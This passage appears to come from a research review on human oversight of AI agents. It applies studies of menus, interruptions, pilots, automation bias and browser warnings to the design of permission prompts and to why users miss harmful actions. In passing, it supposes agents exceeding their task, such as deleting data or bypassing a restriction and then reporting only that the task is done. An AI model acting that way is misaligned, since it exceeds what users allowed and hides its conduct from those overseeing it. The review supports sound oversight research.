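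Accuracy also has a drawback. Findlater and Gajos report that people using highly accurate adaptive menus noticed fewer of the functions they weren't using and later did worse on new tasks. If something similar happens with agents, users of a reliable agent will know less about their own mailbox when the agent eventually makes a mistake.

Mistakes in these experiments did almost no harm. A wrong prediction in the toolbar wasted a glance, and a wrong click in the 2004 study produced a red X and another try. In Horvitz's terms, the loss $B$ from an unwanted action was close to zero, which favors accuracy over predictability. No participant had to notice that the program was about to do damage and stop it. When mistakes are serious, predictability could help in a way the menu studies did not test, because a user who knows what the agent ought to do next is more likely to notice when it does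 something else.

### When to interrupt

A permission prompt often reaches someone who is busy. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of timing an interruption. His 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times in different places to survive. In each run of four and a half minutes, 80 small matching tasks also arrived, in which the player had to pick a shape with the right color or outline. The game kept running while a matching task hid it.

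The *immediate* method opened each matching task as soon as it arrived. The *negotiated* method flashed a brief signal and let the player open or leave the task at any time. The *mediated* method held tasks back until few people were in the air, up to a limit. The *scheduled* method delivered all waiting tasks every 25 seconds. An agent could prompt its user in any of these ways, by opening a window over the user's work, showing a badge on an icon, waiting for a quiet moment, or sending prompts in batches at fixed times.

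Players saved the most jumpers with negotiated interruptions and the fewest with scheduled ones. Immediate interruptions got the matching tasks done soonest but led to the most task switching, stray key presses and wrong matches. The share of attempted matches that were wrong, however, was significantly higher only when compared with the scheduled method. With negotiated interruptions, players took longer to get to the matching tasks than with immediate ones and left more of them undone. McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions as the best general solution, except where even small delays matter.

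A delay is tolerable for most permission prompts, because the agent waits and the action doesn't run. It is a bigger problem for an alert about something the agent is already doing. Of the 36 participants, 17 ranked negotiated interruptions first, but five ranked them last.

McFarlane chose the matching task partly because players in pilot tests couldn't learn to do it automatically, even after two and a half hours. Each match needed a moment's thought, whereas the correct answer to a permission prompt is nearly always yes. His results are therefore evidence about when to ask, but not about whether people would still read the hundredth prompt.

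### Proactive programming assistants

McFarlane's program could estimate how busy a player was by counting jumpers, but a programming assistant has to judge this from the user's typing alone. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people write three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each program. The first version responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but showed a cursor where it was working and attached its messages to the relevant lines of code.

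Participants rated the proactive versions much more disruptive, at 4.61 out of 7 for the second version and 3.78 for the third, compared with 1.56 for the first. Pu and colleagues write that the cursor and attached messages significantly reduced disruptions, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant (p = 0.131), so the main support for their claim is what participants said. Participants took about 17 minutes to finish with each version.

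People also spent less time interpreting each contribution when the assistant was proactive, about 19 seconds instead of 34.5. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, also found that people interpreted proactive suggestions faster. Both papers treat this as a gain in efficiency. The implication for oversight is less clear, because a shorter reading time can mean that a suggestion was easy to understand or that the user read it less carefully. Half of the 18 participants in the laboratory experiment came to rely on the assistant and acted as observers and reviewers. One noticed that they were "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and some worried that they no longer understood their own code. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because each task came with automatic tests and the researchers didn't plant errors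 to see who would find them.

Participants engaged with 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions, found 12% disruptive and ignored or missed the rest. The assistant did best at natural breaks in the work: participants engaged with 73% of interventions that followed a change of several lines and 67% of those that followed a run of the program. Finishing a block of code was a less useful signal, because many of the resulting messages only acknowledged the code and offered further help, and participants ignored around half of them.

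Pu and colleagues had expected a pause in typing to mean that the user had attention to spare, but participants who stopped typing were often working out a problem. An agent that waits for a pause before showing a permission prompt could easily interrupt users in the same situation. Code comments were also ambiguous, since some people write them as instructions and others as notes to themselves.

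In *Need Help?* (2024), another experiment with a programming assistant, participants generally preferred the proactive version to the ordinary one only when the proactive version made suggestions less often. In the five-day field study, developers who had just declined an edit usually rejected the next suggestion too. After a user refuses a proposed action, an agent might therefore do better to wait for new instructions than to propose a variation immediately.

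### Clicking or delegating

Programs now often let users choose, task by task, between direct manipulation and delegation. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people delegate harmless tasks and do dangerous ones themselves. In the study, 73 undergraduates did 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts, users and roles. One group used only the ordinary pages. A second group could also ask a chat assistant to carry out operations on the same data. A third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

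Students used the assistant about as much for deleting records as for reading them, averaging 0.39 chat turns per deletion task, compared with 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them. The differences between operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between participants mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in chat use. Even in the third group, some students rarely or never used the assistant, and the instruction raised the average only modestly.

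Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, and there are several reasons to agree. Chat turns are a rough measure of delegation, since a student who asked to see a post before asking the assistant to delete it would add turns by being careful. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, starting with an update, and students' inexperience with the assistant at that point may have lowered the figure for updates. The records also belonged to the experiment, so a student would have lost nothing by deleting the wrong one, and people might well be more cautious with their own files.

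The experiment measured time, chat turns and actions such as clicks, so it can't show whether students would have caught a wrong deletion. The application made checking easy by automatically opening the relevant page after each operation to show the result, but for a deletion this was too late to prevent the mistake. The paper recommends giving actions taken through the agent confirmations, previews and undo at least as strong as those on the ordinary pages. This is sensible even though the evidence is inconclusive, because a designer who relies on users to keep dangerous jobs for themselves needs evidence that they do, and this experiment found none.

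The paper's recommendation against making delegation the default also goes further than the data support. The reason given is that even an explicit instruction didn't produce uniform use, but the experiment tested an instruction rather than a default, and the ordinary pages stayed visible. A program that opened on the chat window and hid the other controls could have a much larger effect.

Delegation also did not measurably save time. Students who were told to rely on the assistant made about 6 clicks per task, compared with 10 in the group without it, but writing requests and waiting for replies presumably took up the time they saved on clicking.

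### Feeling in control and catching errors

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on whether people feel they caused an outcome when they gave an instruction and a computer did the rest. The experiments used intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is. Psychologists treat this effect as a sign of an immediate feeling of having caused something, which can differ from what people say when asked.

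In the second and better experiment, 50 people tried to collect points by moving a game character. In the specific condition, they pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the character moved that way. In the general condition, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants estimated the time either from the key press to the voice or from the voice to the movement. After each set of 18 trials, they also rated how much they had caused the character's movement.

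Binding appeared between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the movement, whether the instruction was specific or general. In the first experiment, in which 36 people moved a plain square, there was no binding for the final movement either. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt they had caused the computer's response but not the final outcome. The statistics support a slightly weaker claim. The tests used the errors left over after a regression on the length of the interval, and such errors average about zero by construction, so a low value for one interval pushes the other up. What the data show most clearly is that binding was weaker for the outcome than for the response. (The paper says that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern.)

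In their ratings, however, participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement after specific instructions and that they hadn't after general ones, even if they had won points. They were right about the general instructions, since the spacebar gave them no control over the direction. This limits the comparison with agents, because even a vague request to tidy an inbox strongly influences what happens. The researchers suggest adding some friction so that people stop to consider their responsibility for what they ask a computer to do. They didn't test whether friction has this effect, and participants couldn't stop or reverse a move.

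Feeling responsible might motivate a user to check an agent's work, but it doesn't give them the information or skill to find a mistake. The older experiments also give reasons to distrust people's impressions of their own performance. In the 2004 menu study, 16 of 27 participants thought they were most efficient with the menus they had arranged themselves, although these were no faster than the static ones. McFarlane asked his participants to rate things like their motivation and the usefulness of each method from 0 to 10, and the ratings were almost unrelated to their scores. Rankings were more informative, because people tended to play best with the method they liked most. Asking users to compare two interfaces may therefore be more informative than asking how much in control they feel.

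None of these experiments measured how often users catch harmful actions, and a design can improve one outcome without improving another. The predictable toolbar made people feel more in control but no faster, and participants in one later experiment with agents reported high control but blocked few of the harmful actions. To test whether a predictable agent is easier to oversee, researchers would have to vary its predictability while holding its accuracy fixed, as Gajos and colleagues did with the toolbar. They would also have to plant harmful actions for users to catch.

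## Simulator studies of pilots and operators who supervise automation

Pilots and control-room operators supervised automation long before language models could use tools. Researchers often studied them in simulators and planted faults for them to notice. These studies are therefore more relevant to catching an agent's mistakes than the menu and toolbar experiments, in which nothing could go badly wrong.

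### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked which tasks automation leaves to people. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Permission prompts may work no better for overseeing AI agents, since people can click Allow without noticing what they are approving.

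Checking is also difficult when the machine is better at the job than the person. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge thought that operators could at most judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable, and that even this was impossible if human judgment wasn't good enough to make them. The problem is a little less severe with agents, because a user who couldn't have written a piece of login code can still see that deleting the customer database was outside the task.

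Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice and a sense of what the system is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

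She argues mainly from earlier research and reports few numbers of her own. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she recommends that the computer use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if others would be more efficient.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers have long described automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan developed in the 1970s. The version below paraphrases the one in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene*.

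| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person |
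| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees, as with permission prompts. From level 6 upward, the machine acts unless someone intervenes, which is management by exception. An agent with a standing rule that lets it archive mail is at level 7 or 8, depending on whether it reports what it archived.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, an email agent might search the mailbox and identify newsletters by itself, and need consent only to send something.

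The scale describes who does what, but Dekker and Woods point out that it doesn't explain how a supervisor should decide when to step in. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, also doubt that such models describe how people behave outside constrained experiments.

The stages still help organize the results. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. The analysis summarized results by statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

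By the time a permission prompt appears, the agent has normally gathered the information, interpreted it and chosen an action, so the user controls only whether that action is carried out. Showing the user the candidate messages before the agent recommends one would return the choice to them, but it would also give them more work.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether trained people use the power to refuse well. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

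Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the clearance was fine, but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried out the task in an undesirable way.

Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing problems in the implementation, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected, which is also what happens when a language-model agent overreaches.

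*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions already entered for an approach when the pilot changes the landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

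Olson's explanation is that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check the ones that should change to confirm the expected result, so they learn little about anything else the system did. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to archive forty newsletters may find them in the archive and never learn that the agent also emptied the trash.

Poor displays made errors harder to notice. In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Permission prompts have the same problem, since a prompt can show an email's recipient without making a wrong one noticeable.

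Loading clearances into the flight computer automatically was convenient, but it also left pilots knowing less about the current state of the aircraft. They were less likely to notice the impossible descent, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the clearance by hand had presumably forced them to read it.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising, since one might expect distrustful pilots to check more. Perhaps distrust doesn't help much if pilots have no clear idea of what the system is about to do.

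The pilots faced a conflict on every descent, so rarity can't explain why they missed so many. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often pilots miss conflicts in ordinary service, where the mix of situations is different. It does show that professionals with the authority to refuse can consent without knowing what they are consenting to.

### What pilots preferred

Olson and Sarter had earlier surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* (2000). The pilots strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception and to full automation, mostly because consent kept them in control. But they moved toward management by exception when they imagined high time pressure, a high workload or a task that wasn't critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them.

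The preference for management by exception in low-stakes tasks fits Horvitz's analysis, since an unwanted action then does little harm. Time pressure is a harder case. It made pilots worse at catching conflicts before consenting, so less was lost by not asking them, but the conflicts they would have missed are still there when the automation acts on its own. If time is short because the interface demands a quick answer, it is better to let the action wait.

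Many pilots also reported that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. In another study that Olson reviews, more than 75% of the override problems pilots reported involved reprogramming the automation, and the rest involved taking manual control. Redirecting an AI agent can be similarly hard.

### The dilemma of management by exception

Management by exception avoids constant questions, but the supervisor has to decide when something has become an exception. Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this decision using a proposed system of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The system didn't exist, so the researchers showed a mock radar display to four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher and told them the proposed rules.

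In the incident the controllers discussed, an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after reporting that it was starting to climb, and other traffic was about to cross its path. One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble." Having every pilot announce each maneuver would overwhelm the controller. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space, and a general warning would give little information because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group never agreed, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

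Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for a controller deciding when to intervene. An early intervention is hard to justify and has to affect many aircraft, because it isn't yet clear which ones are in danger. If the controller waits for better evidence, little time is left and the situation may already be getting worse. An automatic alarm doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose its threshold, and a fixed threshold tends to trigger the alarm too early or too late.

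Controllers would also find it hard to learn from experience. If they intervene early and nothing bad happens, they can't tell whether they needed to. A user who interrupts an agent halfway through a task has the same problem, because the agent might have corrected itself a few steps later.

Six people discussed an imaginary system with no time limit, so the evidence can't show how often real controllers would act too late. Still, they couldn't agree even with plenty of time to think. The dilemma should be milder for agents that can pause without doing harm, since the user can stop them first and investigate afterward. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and an agent can't easily stop halfway through a batch of payments.

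Dekker and Woods want the machine to report continuously on how much trouble it is having, instead of sounding an alarm at the limit of its ability. Olson describes a case that shows why. After an engine failed on a Boeing 747, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew couldn't easily see this. When they switched it off, the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. An AI agent can similarly conceal its difficulties if it tries three methods that fail, uses a fourth that bypasses a restriction, and reports only that the task is done.

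### Complacency under constant reliability

An operator who has seen a system work for a long time may stop checking it, which researchers call complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults who did three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centered and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand, while a program watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Whenever the program missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

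Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels. Participants did 12 blocks over four sessions.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block on, people with the alternating program caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. Their catch rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Whether the constant program caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. When the researchers turned the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

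Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people and found that the effect depended on having other work. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the program's reliability. This is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because even the more reliable program left participants a malfunction to catch about every five minutes.

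The instructions may have lowered the catch rate in both groups. The researchers told participants that the gauge task was automated and that they should focus on the other two, although they also told them to supervise the program. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between constant and alternating reliability. This setup resembles normal use of an agent, since people delegate a task partly to pay attention to something else.

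Designers could set aside a time when the user's only task is to review the agent's work. The experiments suggest that people check much better under those conditions, though none of them tested such a review. This would be more practical than making agents fail more often, since Bainbridge had already warned that adding artificial failures would make operators distrust the system.

### Following a wrong recommendation

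The program in the complacency experiments sometimes failed to act, but an automated aid can also give people wrong instructions. Researchers call the tendency to rely on an aid instead of checking other information *automation bias*. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, from commission errors, in which a person follows an incorrect instruction from the aid.

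*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students flew a simple simulator, pressing buttons when a gauge entered the red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that told them which button to press and when. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave incorrect instructions on another six.

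| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for students who relied on the instruments. They followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and all but one of them followed at least one.

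The aid improved the students' performance overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the results a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

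On average, the students estimated that the aid reported 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. Since they already thought the aid missed some events, telling users that an agent makes mistakes may do little to make them check. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation can't show which came first.

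In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some had been told in training that they *must* verify each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did having a second person help with the monitoring. (The second person also had multiplication problems to solve.)

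Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The extra teaching had no effect on omission errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. It applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, after an amendment that The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Skitka's results suggest that awareness helps but is not enough, since the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

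### When problems are rare

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed on 12% of events. A good agent may do something harmful much less often, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) imitated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

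The main cause is the criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found, and expertise doesn't prevent it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when these become rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find the effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

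It has also proved hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven changes to the task that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only change that helped was adding short bursts with many targets, in which people learned whether they had been right, but these bursts also caused more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays reduced the shift, so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed.

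A designer could try the same approach with agents by occasionally showing users a fake harmful request. The medical evidence only weakly supports this. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Fake requests would also take users' time, and users who learned about them might assume that an alarming request was another test.

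Rarity can have the opposite effect when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sorted items into categories. As one category became rare, people began to include items they would previously have left out. If responding to permission prompts is more like sorting than searching, users who seldom see a harmful action could start refusing borderline but acceptable actions. No experiment with pilots or baggage screening shows which pattern would apply to permission prompts.

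### Choosing how much to delegate

Much of this research concerns systems that fix the person's role in advance. Dekker and Woods wanted supervisors to be able to choose how detailed their interventions were. The air traffic controllers they studied sometimes found it easier to tell aircraft in general where *not* to go than to direct each one, and this was enough to solve the problem.

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) developed a similar idea for giving instructions. In its *delegation interface*, called Playbook, an operator planning missions for uninhabited aircraft calls a play, as a sports team does. The operator can also specify parts of the play, such as which aircraft or route to use, and the machine works out the rest. This requires the operator and the machine to share a model of how each task divides into smaller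 ones.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in a game of capture the flag with simulated robots. People performed best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload. In another experiment, flexible interfaces gave better results than restricted ones when people supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight. The experiments measured outcomes such as winning and finishing quickly, so they are evidence that choosing how detailed to make instructions helps people get work done. They don't show that it helps people notice a robot doing something it shouldn't.

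Users can already choose how much detail to include in a request to a language-model agent. But a request like "tidy my inbox" doesn't have a fixed, learned meaning the way a play does for an operator. The user may mean only archiving, while the agent may also unsubscribe from mailing lists and delete messages. Saved routines with a known list of steps would bring agents closer to Playbook, at least for tasks that people repeat.

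### From cockpits to open-ended instructions

The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had trouble predicting what aircraft automation would do, even though it has a limited set of modes and pilots train on it. Most users of an agent have had no training, and the agent can carry out the same request in many different ways. They therefore have less basis for knowing what to expect, and noticing an extra action is probably harder for them than the cockpit studies suggest.

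Alarms are also harder to build for agents. A gauge has a red zone, and the students in Skitka's study could compare each instruction with an instrument that was always right. A request to archive newsletters has no such reference, and checking whether a message is a newsletter may mean opening it. Designers can still set alarms for particular actions, such as deleting files or sending mail to a new address, because those are easy to define even when the whole task isn't.

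People who supervise agents have one main advantage over pilots, which is more time to decide. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had to judge clearances while descending, but most permission prompts from an agent can wait. Users lose this advantage if the interface treats an unanswered request as permission after a countdown, because they then have to notice any problem before the time runs out.

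## Field and laboratory studies of warnings and consent dialogs

Most people who see a security warning or a consent dialog have no training in judging it, unlike the pilots in the simulator studies. Researchers have also studied these dialogs with very large numbers of people using their own computers, so some of the evidence is much closer to daily life than evidence from a simulator.

### Three reasons people stop reading

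A user who clicks Allow without reading may be habituated, meaning their attention to a repeated signal has weakened. They may instead have learned that prompts are almost always harmless, or have stopped reading because they can't tell from the text whether an action is safe. All three explanations look the same in a log of approvals.

A new design may regain a habituated user's attention, but it won't help with someone who has good reason to expect another harmless prompt. Removing needless prompts should help with both problems, but it won't help a user who doesn't understand the command and would have to guess even with their full attention on it.

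In signal detection theory, habituation and unintelligible text lower sensitivity because the user gets less evidence from the prompt. Expecting prompts to be harmless shifts the criterion, so the user requires more evidence before refusing.

Experiments often fail to separate habituation from expectation. Showing people the same harmless dialog fifty times weakens their attention, but it also teaches them to expect it to be harmless. To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep the number of prompts fixed and vary how many are false alarms. The fall in testers' catch rate over a coding session could have either cause.

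It may be reasonable for users to expect a prompt to be harmless. In the invented example used earlier, checking a prompt takes six seconds and an unwanted action wastes four minutes. With those figures, reading every prompt saves time only if more than one in 40 is for an unwanted action, even if the reader catches them all. If an unwanted action would destroy eight hours of work, the threshold drops to one in 4,800. A user who has approved 200 harmless prompts in a row has good evidence that the rate is below one in 40, but almost no evidence about whether it is below one in 4,800.

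Knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant.

### Accepting whatever looks like a license agreement

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Some versions asked politely or had button labels that presented the decision as voluntary. Politeness reduced consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested it would increase it. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software license agreement.

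Böhme and Köpsell think that years of license agreements had trained people to accept, and that this habit outweighed a small positive effect of politeness. They used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes a passage from their paper saying that more than half of the users took less than eight seconds, too little time to read the whole notice.

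The experiment is strong evidence that a dialog's appearance influences how users answer it, and users apparently picked up the habit from other programs. But users could reasonably accept or decline, so the results can't provide a catch rate. They also don't show whether users were habituated to such dialogs or had learned to believe that the terms never matter.

Sauro found similar behavior in the logs of about 2,500 people installing consumer software. The median time on the license screen was six seconds. Assuming that reading the agreement takes at least two minutes, he estimated that at most 8% read it in full. He attributes this to people having no real choice, because declining meant not getting the software. A permission prompt from an agent offers more of a choice, since refusing one action doesn't have to end the task.

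In a talk titled *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme (2011) argued that every false alarm or needless prompt uses up attention that users could give to other prompts. A designer who adds one more prompt therefore leaves users with less attention for every other program that relies on it.

### Android permissions that users couldn't judge

In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions before the user installed an app, and the user could accept them all or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users about this list and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. The researchers didn't tell the second group that the study was about security.

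In each study, about 17% of participants looked at the list of permissions. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had previously installed an app on their own, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it but didn't look said they used to. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps requesting her location because so many did. The list appeared for about 90% of apps, so people had many chances to get used to it.

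Besides paying little attention to permissions, people often misunderstood them. In the survey, only eight of 302 people correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the laboratory, people explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average 39% of their explanations were correct. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers had directed people's attention to the text, so habituation can't explain these mistakes.

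Some of the confusion came from large, vague headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. If every app seems to have alarming powers, people have little reason to compare their permissions.

People also struggled to work out what an app could not do. To know that network access didn't include sending texts, a user had to know that texting had its own permission, and Android had 134 permissions at the time. A user who sees an agent ask before sending email faces a similar problem, because the prompt doesn't show which other actions the agent can take without asking.

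Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of technical resources, and hiding permissions that carry no clear risk. They advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until users understood them better. Five of the 25 laboratory participants had noticed permissions at some point and could explain at least 70% of those they described. Felt and colleagues thought this minority could help others by warning them in app reviews. Reviews work less well for agents, because a command written for one person's task usually has no other users to review it.

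### Millions of browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to about 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from users who shared usage statistics. Malware warnings flag sites that distribute harmful software, phishing warnings flag sites that trick people into giving away information such as passwords, and certificate warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity.

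| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Clicks needed in Firefox | Continued in Chrome | Clicks needed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

The share of malware and phishing warnings at which people turned back ranged from 77% to 93%. Nearly all the warnings were correct, so this is close to the share of dangerous sites that people avoided after a warning. This is good evidence against the view that people ignore every warning. There were too few false alarms to measure how well people tell dangerous sites from safe ones.

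The certificate figures are harder to interpret. Many of these warnings result from a badly configured server, so a user may be right to continue. Firefox also recorded only 10,976 certificate warnings, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome, and its 33% comes from people using a test version of the browser.

Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons for the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and called the connection untrusted. Chrome didn't let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most careful, and this could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome asked again on every visit. A user who turns back at one site's warning but visits another site nine times would continue through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Two agents' approval rates could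 differ in the same way if only one remembers what the user has allowed.

Requiring more clicks doesn't seem to have stopped many people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people continued in Chrome. Of those who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt think users may decide once and then click as often as necessary. The browsers differed in other ways too, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would.

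The results also show signs of fatigue. People continued through 81.8% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error in Chrome (56% of certificate warnings), compared with 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates (17.6% of certificate warnings). They clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the cause may be learned expectation rather than fatigue. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate often surprises people because the site worked before.

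Technically skilled users were not always more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning. This mixed evidence gives no reason to assume that programmers who use coding agents will be especially careful.

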